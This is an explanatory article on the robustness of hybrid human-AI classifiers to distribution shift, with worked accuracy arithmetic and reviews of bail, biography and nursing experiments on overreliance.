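# Robustness of hybrid human-AI classification systems to changes in the environment

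## What it means for a hybrid classifier to be robust

A classifier sorts cases into categories. It might decide whether a scan shows a tumour, a purchase is fraudulent, or a forum post breaks the rules. In a hybrid classification system, both a person and an automated classifier affect which category a case is given. Hospitals, banks and social networks use such systems because people and software tend to be good at different parts of the job. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro et al., 2022) points out that software can process large volumes of cases with statistical precision. People learn from a handful of examples and can use information that the software never receives in a usable form.

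Developers fit an automated classifier to past cases and test it on more cases of the same sort. The classifier becomes less accurate when conditions later change, such as when a hospital buys a different scanner, fraudsters find a new trick, or a platform rewrites its policy on hate speech. In a hybrid system, the person may catch what the machine now gets wrong. But if the person has come to rely on the machine, or the rule for dividing the work no longer fits the cases, the hybrid may lose more accuracy than either would alone. To find out which happens in a given system, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone and the hybrid, each before and after the change. Few studies include all six measurements.

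### Three ways to join a person and a machine

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces most hybrid systems to three basic workflows. The most popular by far is advice, in which the machine shows its prediction and a person decides. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with the software's assessment on the same screen but is free to ignore that assessment. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid decision-making, describes a simpler version in which the person only accepts or rejects the machine's answer.

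Under deferral, a rule or an algorithm assigns each case to either the machine or a person to judge alone. For example, social networks use software to remove plainly prohibited posts and send ambiguous ones to moderators, who can apply cultural context and common sense. The simplest rule sends the person every case on which the machine's confidence is low. More elaborate algorithms also learn from past decisions which cases the person tends to judge correctly.

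In a combination, a person and a machine judge the same case separately, and a fixed rule, such as averaging or voting, merges their judgements. Astronomers have searched for supernovae this way, merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. A school would be doing the same if it averaged a teacher's mark for an essay with a program's mark and passed or failed the pupil on the result.

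Working systems often combine deferral and advice. In Leitão and colleagues' running example, fraud detection, a model decides most purchases and defers only the hard ones, perhaps 5%, to human analysts. The analysts also see the model's score, which serves as advice. If the model gets worse, it can cause errors both in the purchases it decides itself and, by misleading the analysts, in the ones it defers.

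The arrangement matters for robustness because it determines how a machine's mistake can reach the final classification. With advice, the mistake gets through only if a person accepts it. With deferral, no person checks the cases that the machine classifies itself, so its mistakes on those cases become final. With a combination, the outcome depends on how much weight the merging rule gives the machine and on whether the person classified the case correctly.

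### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it now meets. Cases that resemble the classifier's training data are in-distribution, and cases that do not are out-of-distribution. To tell the kinds of shift apart, write X for what is known about a case and Y for its true category. The probability of meeting a particular pair of the two can be split in either of two ways:

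P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

where P(Y | X) is the probability of a category given the facts of the case. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models what students know, sorts shifts by which of these factors moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a clinic that used to see mostly young adults starts to see elderly patients. For a given X-ray and history, each diagnosis is as likely as before, but the classifier may do badly because its training data included few elderly patients and its estimate of P(Y | X) is poor for them.

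Label shift is a change in how common the categories are, P(Y), while the cases within each category look the same as before. Suppose a test flags 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If one patient in ten is sick, two thirds of the flagged patients are sick. If the disease becomes rarer, so that one patient in a hundred has it, only about 15% of the flagged patients are sick, although the test itself has not changed. The shift is easy to underrate because overall accuracy barely changes (94.5% before, 95% after). It still matters for a hybrid, because a doctor may have learned to take flags seriously when most of them were correct, and most are now false alarms.

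Concept drift is a change in the link P(Y | X) itself, so that the same input belongs in a different category. Punzi and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a post may be acceptable at one time and not at another because platforms often update their guidelines and outside events alter what a message means. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a classifier tries to estimate. A human moderator can read a new guideline and apply it the same day, while the software usually needs new training examples.

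Real changes rarely fit only one of these categories. During the coronavirus pandemic, new diagnosis codes came into use, and prediction models trained on the older codes got worse from 2020 onwards. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, both the frequency of the codes and the relationships between them had changed. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions that changing patient demographics in the same period forced the deactivation of a widely used sepsis-alert system. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* lists the population, the imaging devices, the way staff take the images and the prevalence of the disease as factors that can alter an algorithm's performance once it is in use. A screening programme that expands into a new region could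 easily change all four at once.

Unlike a machine working alone, a hybrid is also exposed to changes in its human reviewers. Experienced reviewers leave, or a backlog gives those who remain less time per case. Leitão and colleagues note that decision-makers learn new concepts, revise their beliefs and respond to outside influences, and that reviewers may become temporarily unavailable. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA, the American medical regulator, asked for practical ways to track AI devices after they go into use. The document lists user behaviour and the fit with the clinic's workflow among the things that can affect performance, along with drift in patients and data.

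In the notation above, this changes the distribution of the person's judgements given the case, P(H | X), where H is the judgement, but P(X, Y) may stay the same. Engineers who monitor only the incoming cases and their true categories would then not notice the change. In an advice system, the person's judgement also depends on the machine's output, so a change in the machine can change how the person judges. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which a better AI model made the team perform worse.

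### Two meanings of "more brittle"

The claim that hybrids are more brittle than people or machines can mean two things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

A system's drop is its accuracy before a change in the environment minus its accuracy after it, in percentage points. In one sense, a hybrid is more brittle than the person and the machine if its drop is larger than either of theirs.

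The other claim is that, after the change, the hybrid is at least as accurate as the better of the two parties working alone. If it is less accurate, whoever runs it would do better to use only that party. Nalisnick and colleagues have this sense in mind when they write that one would hope for a team never to do worse than its best member. There are limits to this that better design cannot remove. They cite Peng and colleagues, who showed that for predictors whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, any non-trivial deterministic rule for combining them will in some situations do worse than even the worse predictor.

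A system that starts with higher accuracy can lose more of it than the others and still be the most accurate after the change. If a change is so severe that every case becomes a coin toss, a hybrid that started at 92% drops 42 points and a person who started at 80% drops 30, but both end at 50%, so the hybrid is never worse than the person. The same effect occurs in milder form whenever part of the hybrid's lead came from cases that the change has made hard for everyone.

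A hospital deciding what to run next month cares about accuracy after the change. The size of the drop matters more to someone who has only the old test results, because it measures how far those results overstate present accuracy. A hybrid with excellent test results and a large drop is easy to trust for too long. Comparing drops requires all six measurements, while comparing accuracy after the change requires only the three taken after it.

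### A worked example

Suppose a deferral system receives 1,000 cases, of which the machine keeps 800 and defers 200 to a person. Before the environment changes, the machine is right on 95% of the cases it keeps and would be right on 60% of the deferred cases. The person would be right on 80% of either group. After the change, the machine's accuracy on the kept cases falls to 70%, and so does the person's accuracy on the deferred cases. The other two accuracies and the assignment of cases stay the same. The table gives the number of correct classifications before and after the change.

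| | 800 kept cases | 200 deferred cases | All 1,000 cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 760 → 560 | 120 → 120 | 88% → 68% | 20 points |
| Person alone | 640 → 640 | 160 → 140 | 80% → 78% | 2 points |
| Hybrid | 760 → 560 | 160 → 140 | 92% → 70% | 22 points |

The hybrid's drop is the sum of the machine's and the person's, because each got worse only on the cases the hybrid assigns to it. At 70%, the hybrid is still ahead of the machine, but the person alone would now get 78%.

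Neither outcome is inevitable, and a small change to the numbers can produce one without the other. If the machine falls only to 85% on the kept cases, the machine alone ends at 80%, the person at 78% and the hybrid at 82%. The hybrid has still dropped the most (10 points, against 8 for the machine and 2 for the person), but it is still the most accurate. The person would do better alone once the machine's accuracy on the kept cases fell below 80%, which is what the person would score on them.

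A hybrid's accuracy can stay the same even when both the machine and the person get worse. Suppose the machine's accuracy falls only on the 200 cases it defers, from 60% to 40%, and the person's falls only on the 800 cases the machine keeps, from 80% to 70%. Across all 1,000 cases, the machine's accuracy falls from 88% to 84% and the person's from 80% to 72%. The hybrid's stays at 92%, because each got worse only on cases the other handles.

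If the assignment of cases stays fixed and neither the human nor the machine becomes more accurate on any cases, a deferral system's accuracy falls by an amount between zero and the sum of the human's and the machine's separate drops. The size of the fall depends on whether the change affects the cases each party handles. It may be near the upper end of the range, because the machine handles most of the cases in such systems and any general decline in its accuracy will affect them. If the change also disrupts the rule that assigns cases, the bound no longer holds.

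### How hybrids do when nothing changes

A hybrid has complementary performance when it is more accurate than both the person alone and the machine alone. In the worked example, the hybrid has it before the change (92% against 88% and 80%) and loses it afterwards. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, formally define it as a yes-or-no property of a system on a particular dataset, which holds if the hybrid's error is smaller than both the person's and the machine's. They point out that a hybrid can pass this test and still perform poorly if the person and the machine each perform worse alone. Checking the property requires knowing the right answers, so it describes past cases and cannot guide the decision on the current one. They also write that current formulations of complementarity do not specify how well it must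 hold up under distribution shift or when one may expect it to persist.

The standard reference on how often hybrids have complementary performance is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. It covers 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other, which is not the same as a difference in percentage points.

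On average, the hybrids performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size (g) of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (g = +0.64). For tasks in which participants chose among fixed options, as in classification, the average effect size relative to the better party was −0.27.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the hybrid beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the hybrid did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used one design for several tasks. On images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better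 at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are about advice and provide almost no evidence about deferral or combination.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, uses a pipeline of AI agents to find papers, extract the numbers and update the results as new work appears. It reports 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. The hybrids again beat people alone (g of +0.53) and again fell short of whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effects, because most of the papers have no measurement of the AI alone, and it shrinks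 to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The pipeline also excludes simple predictive models and shallow classifiers and includes tasks such as writing, so its results are weaker evidence about classification than the older study. Still, the pattern was the same in an almost entirely new set of papers, and stronger AI has evidently not removed the shortfall.

### What this predicts for a weakened machine

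Suppose a shift now makes the machine worse and leaves the person's own skill untouched. The experiments without a shift support two opposite predictions.

The hopeful view is that the split in the 2024 meta-analysis predicts what happens when the environment changes. Hybrids did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better than the person, and they outperformed both when the person was better. If a change makes the machine worse than the person, the pair would move from the first group to the second. The person would discount the machine's bad answers and keep the useful ones, so the hybrid would outperform both. Its performance would then have to drop less than the machine's, since it started below the machine and finished above it.

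The pessimistic prediction is that the person keeps trusting the machine at the old rate after its accuracy falls. In a crude model, a person who is right 80% of the time adopts the machine's answer on a random 60% of cases. If the machine is 88% accurate, the hybrid scores 84.8%, better than the person and worse than the machine, which is consistent with the meta-analysis. If the machine's accuracy falls to 68%, the hybrid's falls to 72.8%. The hybrid drops 12 points while the machine drops 20, so by that measure the person has limited the loss. But the hybrid now scores more than 7 points below what the person would have scored alone. This is overreliance, following the machine when it is wrong, and here it arises without any change in the person's behaviour.

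We cannot tell from the meta-analysis which of the two readings is right, because it compares different experiments and does not follow one group of people through a change. The bird and hotel-review experiments give another reason to be cautious about the hopeful reading. The AI was equally accurate in both, but the people were better at one task than at the other. If hybrids do well when people are better than the machine because those people know the task, then making the machine worse does not reproduce that condition, since the people are no more expert than before and get worse advice.

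A hybrid's robustness seems to depend heavily on whether people can find out that the machine has changed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study was a single session with no practice and a median of 30 cases. When participants got this feedback, hybrids did somewhat better relative to the better of the human or AI alone, by 0.34 on the same scale, though the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69 and no study had varied feedback deliberately. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants came to side with a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals, but not when they had none. Learning to follow a good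 machine is easier to imagine than noticing that a trusted one has gone bad, but both depend on seeing outcomes, and in much real classification work people learn the outcome months later or never.

When the machine only gives advice, as discussed so far, a person sees every case and could in principle react. Under a fixed deferral rule, the person doesn't see the cases the machine keeps, so can't react to them. In the worked example, the person would have classified 640 of the 800 kept cases correctly, 80 more than the weakened machine, but the machine keeps those cases until somebody measures its accuracy again and changes the rule.

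## Bail and biography predictions on groups the model had not seen

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) took all six measurements for an advice system, using cases both like and unlike those in the AI's training data.

The researchers wanted to know why people with AI advice so rarely outperform the AI alone. They suspected that the usual experiments overstate the AI's advantage by testing it on a random sample of the same data it learned from. They tested the prediction that the AI would make more mistakes on cases from outside that data, and that people would then have more to contribute.

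### Three tasks and a missing group

The ICPSR dataset comes from the US Department of Justice and covers defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009. The task is to predict whether someone released before trial will break the terms of release by missing a court date or getting arrested again. Liu and colleagues kept 40,551 defendants and seven facts about each: gender, age, race, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and failures to appear in court.

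COMPAS, a dataset that became well known through a ProPublica article on machine bias, covers 7,214 defendants and has a similar set of facts about them. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. BIOS contains 205,360 short biographies from the web, and the task is to predict whether the subject is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues chose these five from 29 professions because a classifier confused them with one another most.

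The researchers created a distribution shift by leaving one group out of each classifier's training data. The ICPSR classifier was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over. For COMPAS, the cut-off was 26. The BIOS classifier was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters. In what follows, a familiar case comes from the group the classifier was trained on, and an unfamiliar case comes from the group left out. These terms refer to the classifier's training data, not to the participants, who had no particular experience with either group.

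All three classifiers were linear support vector machines, which add up a learned weight for each fact or word and choose a category from the total. Liu and colleagues chose these models, which were simple even for 2021, because they are easy to explain to a layperson. A current language model would probably do much better on the biographies, so the accuracies below are best read as a record of older models.

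### What the participants did

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned them at random to six groups of 216. After a short training phase, each person classified 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases.

One group never saw the AI, and its results show how accurate people were alone. The other five groups trained on five or six examples, each shown with the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. Static explanations used colours to mark the facts or words that had pushed the prediction one way or the other. Interactive explanations let participants make changes, such as altering a defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

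Two of these five groups classified the 20 cases without the AI after training with it. The other three saw the AI's prediction on every case and made the final decision themselves, so they are the hybrids. One of them had static explanations throughout, one had interactive explanations throughout, and one trained with interactive explanations and then worked with static ones.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases

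The paper's main text reports the hybrids' results only as a gain or loss relative to the AI. Their absolute accuracy is in the supplementary material and in Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Empowering Humans with Machines* (2024). Each cell in the table shows the percentage accuracy on familiar cases, then on unfamiliar ones, with the drop in percentage points in brackets. A negative drop means that accuracy was higher on the unfamiliar cases.

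| Dataset | People alone | AI alone | Hybrid, static explanations | Hybrid, interactive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9 → 55.9 (5.0) | 68.4 → 55.0 (13.4) | 61.5 → 56.2 (5.3) | 60.7 → 55.6 (5.1) |
| COMPAS | 60.0 → 54.5 (5.5) | 65.5 → 56.1 (9.4) | 58.6 → 56.1 (2.5) | 59.4 → 56.3 (3.1) |
| BIOS | 63.5 → 68.4 (−4.9) | 84.1 → 76.6 (7.5) | 73.4 → 73.5 (−0.1) | 72.4 → 72.8 (−0.4) |

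The hybrid that switched from interactive to static explanations dropped 5.8 points on ICPSR, gained 0.1 on COMPAS and dropped 1.7 on BIOS.

Each figure for people or hybrids is based on 2,160 answers, so the margin of error is roughly two points either way, and about four for the difference between two drops. These margins would be wider if they accounted for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other. So the hybrids lost about as much as people alone on ICPSR, and their apparent advantage over people on COMPAS could be chance. Their advantage over the AI is much larger than the margin on both datasets.

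None of these hybrids' scores clearly dropped more than those of both the people and the machine. BIOS comes closest to an unwelcome result, because people alone scored almost five points higher on the short biographies while the hybrids' scores did not change. The shorter biographies helped the people and hurt the machine, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

Liu and colleagues found no complementary performance on any of the three datasets. On ICPSR after the change, people alone, the AI alone and the hybrids all score within about a point of 56%, where guessing scores 50%. None of them would help much with decisions about young defendants, and the differences between them hardly matter. On COMPAS, the hybrids match the AI or score slightly below it. On BIOS, they beat people alone by three to five points and trail the AI by about the same amount. The AI alone is therefore still the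 most accurate option on BIOS, as it was before the change, when the hybrids trailed it by 10 to 12 points.

### Why a narrower gap is not robustness

Liu and colleagues emphasize the accuracy gap between the hybrid and the AI, which was smaller on unfamiliar cases in all three datasets. On ICPSR, the hybrid with static explanations scored 6.2 points below the AI on familiar cases and 0.2 points above it on unfamiliar ones. The gap narrows whenever the AI loses accuracy faster than the hybrid does, so a smaller gap does not show that people compensated for the AI's errors. In this case, the hybrid's own accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.2%.

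The performance gap with the AI can't measure how well human-AI collaboration copes with a changed environment, because it improved most among people who never saw the AI. On ICPSR, these people moved from 7.5 points below the AI to 0.9 points above it, a bigger swing than in any of the three groups that received AI advice. On BIOS, their gap shrank by 12 points, again more than in any group with advice.

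Liu and colleagues give the same caution, noting that people might perform exactly as before while the AI gets worse. They prefer the gap because the random draw gave each group slightly different cases, and comparing people with the AI on the same cases removes that noise. The gap also suits their question, which was when hybrids might overtake the AI. An assessment of robustness has to start with the drop in performance.

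### How the machine's drop passes through a person

Some arithmetic shows how much of the hybrid's drop comes from the machine and how much from the way people treat its advice. Take a task with two categories, and let

- a be the probability that the AI is right,
- r the probability that the person gives the AI's answer when it is right,
- w the probability that the person gives the AI's answer when it is wrong.

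The person ends up right in two situations. Either the AI is right and the person agrees, which has probability a·r, or the AI is wrong and the person disagrees, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − w). With only two categories, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. So

hybrid accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w) = (1 − w) + a·(r + w − 1)

If a shift lowers a and leaves r and w unchanged, the hybrid's accuracy drops by (r + w − 1) times the AI's drop. Since r and w are each at most 1, so is the multiplier, and the hybrid cannot drop further than its AI. The multiplier is 1 for someone who copies every prediction, so their accuracy falls as much as the AI's. If someone follows 60% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones, the multiplier is 0 and their accuracy does not change.

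Suppose people follow 90% of the AI's right predictions and 70% of its wrong ones, and the AI's accuracy falls from 85% to 65%. The multiplier is 0.6, so the AI's 20-point drop becomes a 12-point drop for the hybrid, from 81% to 69%. The drop was also 12 points in the earlier crude model because a person who copies a random 60% of the AI's answers has the same multiplier.

Now let the shift disturb people's behaviour as well. On the new cases they follow right predictions only 80% of the time and wrong ones 90% of the time. The hybrid scores 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.1, or 55.5%. It has dropped 25.5 points, more than the machine. Writing 1 for before the change and 2 for after, the drop has three parts:

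drop = (a₁ − a₂)(r₁ + w₁ − 1) + a₂(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − a₂)(w₂ − w₁)

Here the three terms are 12 points from the AI's own decline, 6.5 from people rejecting more of its good advice, and 7 from people accepting more of its bad advice. A two-category advice system can decline more than its AI does only through the last two terms. Whether it does depends on how r and w change when the cases change, which has to be measured in experiments.

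### Did people notice?

Liu gives both rates for every group, including the people who never saw a prediction. For them, "following" the AI means happening to give the same answer. The table compares that group with the hybrid that had static explanations, and again lists familiar cases first.

| Dataset and group | Agreement when the AI was right (r) | Agreement when the AI was wrong (w) |
|---|---|---|
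| ICPSR, prediction hidden | 78.2 → 73.7 | 77.6 → 65.6 |
| ICPSR, prediction shown | 85.0 → 79.8 | 87.1 → 75.1 |
| COMPAS, prediction hidden | 77.4 → 73.6 | 71.8 → 67.5 |
| COMPAS, prediction shown | 77.3 → 79.6 | 79.7 → 74.7 |
| BIOS, prediction hidden | 70.5 → 79.6 | 53.6 → 38.9 |
| BIOS, prediction shown | 84.8 → 89.8 | 63.0 → 66.6 |

On familiar ICPSR cases, the advised group followed wrong predictions about as often as right ones, which suggests no ability to tell them apart. On unfamiliar cases, w fell by 12 points and r by only 5. On the cases this group saw, the AI's accuracy went from 67.7% to 56.0%. Had r and w stayed put, the formula gives a drop of 8.4 points for the hybrid. The lower w wins back 5.3 of those and the lower r costs 2.9, so the expected drop is about 6. (The measured one was 5.3. The published rates are averages over participants, so the match isn't exact.)

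The lower w on unfamiliar cases is hard to attribute to how people handle advice, because w also fell by 12 points, from 77.6% to 65.6%, in the group that could not see the AI's predictions. Liu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that people detect the AI's mistakes more accurately on such cases. The simpler explanation is that people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes less often on younger defendants than on older ones. This gives a hybrid some protection, but it depends on the cases, and another shift could just as well lead people and the AI to share more mistakes.

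The difference between the shown and hidden rows measures how much the advice itself influenced people. Seeing a wrong prediction raised agreement with it by 9.5 points on both familiar and unfamiliar ICPSR cases. For COMPAS, the increase was 7.9 points on familiar cases and 7.2 on unfamiliar ones. In both bail-type tasks, people seem to have relied on the AI about as much on unfamiliar cases, where it was weaker, as on familiar ones.

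In BIOS, seeing a wrong prediction raised people's agreement with it by 9.4 points on the longer biographies and by 27.7 points on the short ones. The other two hybrids showed the same jump, to 28 and 31 points, so overreliance grew under shift. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short text leaves people unsure, so they rely on the model. People may have been less confident, but those working alone were more accurate on the short texts, so any extra doubt was misplaced.

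The two-category formula isn't exact for BIOS, because a person who rejects a wrong profession can still pick another wrong one, but the published rates allow a rough split of the effect. On short biographies, seeing the prediction added about 7.5 points to overall accuracy through cases the AI had right and subtracted about 2.4 through cases it had wrong, for a net gain of 5.1 points. The net gain on long biographies was 9.9 points, so advice was only about half as useful after the shift.

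### More reliance under shift

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that under covariate shift people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases. This fits the BIOS results but conflicts with the raw agreement rates for ICPSR, where people agreed with the AI less on unfamiliar defendants. The conflict is weaker after comparison with decisions made when the predictions were hidden, because the AI's advice then appears to have influenced people about as much on unfamiliar defendants as on familiar ones.

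The set-ups also differ. Liu and colleagues describe Chiang and Yin's experiment as one about people who are aware of a distribution shift. Their own interface did not show how closely a case resembled the training data, and they list adding such an indicator as an idea for later work.

Heavier reliance on the AI under shift does not necessarily make a hybrid brittle. If r and w both rise by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d(2a − 1). Following the AI 10 points more often across the board therefore adds 3 points of accuracy if the AI is still right 65% of the time, but subtracts 2 points if its accuracy has fallen to 40%. Heavier reliance does harm when w rises much more than r, or when the AI is right less than half the time. To determine whether increased reliance made the hybrid worse, researchers need to measure reliance separately for cases where the model was right and cases where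 it was wrong.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomized experiments on the rules of thumb people use to decide how much to rely on a model when they get little feedback on its performance. Their results suggest that people go by how often the model agrees with them. This cue is easy to use and often sensible, but it fails when a shift leads both the person and the model into the same errors, because agreement then stays high while accuracy falls.

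### Choices that widened the AI's loss

Liu and colleagues wanted a large fall in the AI's accuracy, so that any change in people's behaviour would show up. They sorted each dataset into ten bins by age or text length, tried several ways of dividing the bins and kept the one that produced the biggest difference in the AI's accuracy. They also considered splitting by gender but rejected it because it lowered accuracy by only about one point on ICPSR and three on BIOS. An AI doesn't always do badly on a group it has never seen, and the drops in the table don't measure the size of a typical shift.

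They then drew 180 familiar and 180 unfamiliar cases, using five random seeds, and kept the draw with the largest difference. With samples of that size, chance alone moves the AI's measured drop on ICPSR by about five points in a typical draw. Picking the largest of five independent draws would add nearly six points on average. So a good part of the AI's 13.4-point drop may come from choosing familiar cases that happened to be easy for it and unfamiliar ones that happened to be hard. According to the paper's appendix, the familiar sample was indeed easier for the AI than the full test set.

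The selection of cases did not depend on how well people did on them. It probably still lowered people's performance somewhat, because people and the AI often err on the same cases, but it must have lowered the AI's performance most. The comparison therefore favours people and hybrids, which partly explains the finding that hybrids dropped less than the AI. That finding probably still holds on ICPSR, but with a margin of a couple of points instead of eight.

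The test sets also had balanced labels, so half of the defendants in each went on to break the terms of release or reoffend. Guessing would therefore score 50% on every set, which makes the results easier to compare. Balancing the labels also rules out label shift, although a younger population could easily differ in how often people miss court dates.

The participants were crowdworkers rather than judges, and Liu and colleagues accept that judges might perform differently with AI advice, though they add that the task is hard for judges as well. The typical participant spent about nine minutes on the whole job and saw both kinds of case in one sitting. The study therefore did not test the situation where overreliance would be the greatest concern, in which people get used to a reliable model over months before its accuracy declines.

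The split between the two groups is sharp, whereas a system in use would more likely see a gradual rise in unfamiliar cases. If a tenth of a court's defendants were under 25, a 5.3-point drop in accuracy on that tenth would lower overall accuracy by about half a point. Few people would notice so small a change, even though all the added errors would be in young defendants' cases.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

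Interactive explanations, which Liu and colleagues hoped would let people probe the AI and find its weak reasoning, did not improve accuracy in any of the three tasks or lower w. On ICPSR, people who had them throughout agreed with wrong predictions on familiar defendants 90.7% of the time, the highest rate of any group. Yet 83% of these people found the live assistance useful, compared with 63% of those with static explanations. On COMPAS, the figures were 81% and 52%. User satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to whether people can tell when a classifier is failing.

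Interviews with 15 students before the main experiment suggest one reason. Participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation clashed with their intuition, which can lead people to reject correct predictions as well as wrong ones. For example, the ICPSR classifier treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release, but one participant thought it should be the opposite. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the pattern arises because people facing serious consequences restrain themselves.

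Removing the live prediction after training lowered w. On unfamiliar ICPSR cases, people who trained with interactive explanations and then worked unaided shared the AI's errors 66% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% in the three hybrids. They scored 60.1%, the best result on those cases, but this was partly luck, because the AI also did better on the cases they were given. Their 1.3-point lead over the AI was not significant. On short biographies, the same arrangement scored 67.0%, while the hybrids scored 71% to 74%. The AI was still right on three quarters of those cases, and people lost more by working without its advice than they gained by avoiding its mistakes.

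Other researchers have tried teaching people about AI systems. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested training in machine-learning literacy. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an experiment with 234 people on a debugging exercise, in which participants critically examine the AI's performance to learn to judge it better. The motive is distribution shift, since an AI's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its advice on cases from another, and people need some other basis for deciding when to trust it.

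According to the formula, if such training only makes people warier, so that r and w fall by the same amount, it helps only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. For defendants under 25 in ICPSR, where the AI was right on 56% of the advised group's cases, a 10-point fall in both would lower people's accuracy by 1.2 points. To break even, w has to fall about 1.3 times as far as r. People's doubt has to be more selective when the AI is more accurate; at 75% accuracy, w has to fall three times as far as r.

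A warning attached to a particular case might avoid some of that harm. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a study of human–AI collaboration, takes this approach with outliers, which are cases far from the rest of the data. Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar idea, showing people how closely each case resembles the training set. Such a warning can leave people's trust in the AI intact on familiar cases, where that trust is warranted. On flagged cases, people learn that the AI is more likely to be wrong, but not which of its predictions are wrong. They still have to work that out from what they know about the case, and participants working alone were right about young defendants only 56% of the time.

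## Nurses assessing patients with a misleading early-warning score

The people who predicted bail outcomes scored little better than chance on their own, so they had little skill for bad advice to undermine. Nurses reading a patient's chart know far more about their task. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, tested how wrong predictions affect nurses' assessments in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025).

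### Ten patients and four displays

The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They monitored patients remotely, judging from the data on a screen who would soon need urgent care. Each assessed ten historical cases from intensive care. The screen always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, and the researchers varied what an AI tool added to them:

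- nothing
- a percentage giving the predicted likelihood of an emergency
- annotations highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale from 1 to 10, according to the researchers' account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The scale starts at 0 in Ohio State University's press release, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The algorithm's predictions were accurate for some of the ten patients and badly misleading for others, so the researchers could compare the same display under both conditions.

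The study therefore measured nurses alone and nurses with advice. The press release quotes the researchers as finding that neither the nurses nor the algorithm was superior in all cases, but both accounts omit a figure for the algorithm alone. Without one, we can't tell whether the advised nurses outperformed the algorithm, or whether their performance fell more than the algorithm's when the score was misleading.

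### What a change of −100% means

A nurse who judges well gives high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. The outcome measure is how far the ratings separate the two groups, expressed as a percentage change from the separation nurses achieved without AI.

Suppose unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A change of +60% widens the gap to 4.8. A change of −100% closes it, so the ratings no longer help distinguish emergencies from other patients. Beyond −100%, nurses are more concerned, on average, about the other patients than about the emergencies.

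Nurses did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. With the most misleading predictions, their ratings ranged from nearly useless to wrong in direction.

Neither account gives the original gap, so the 108% loss may be small in absolute terms. If unaided nurses separated the groups by only 1 point out of 10, it would be a swing of just over a point. For comparison, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 working clinicians chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. On a set of diagnoses that an AI model mostly got wrong, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time after seeing the model's prediction.

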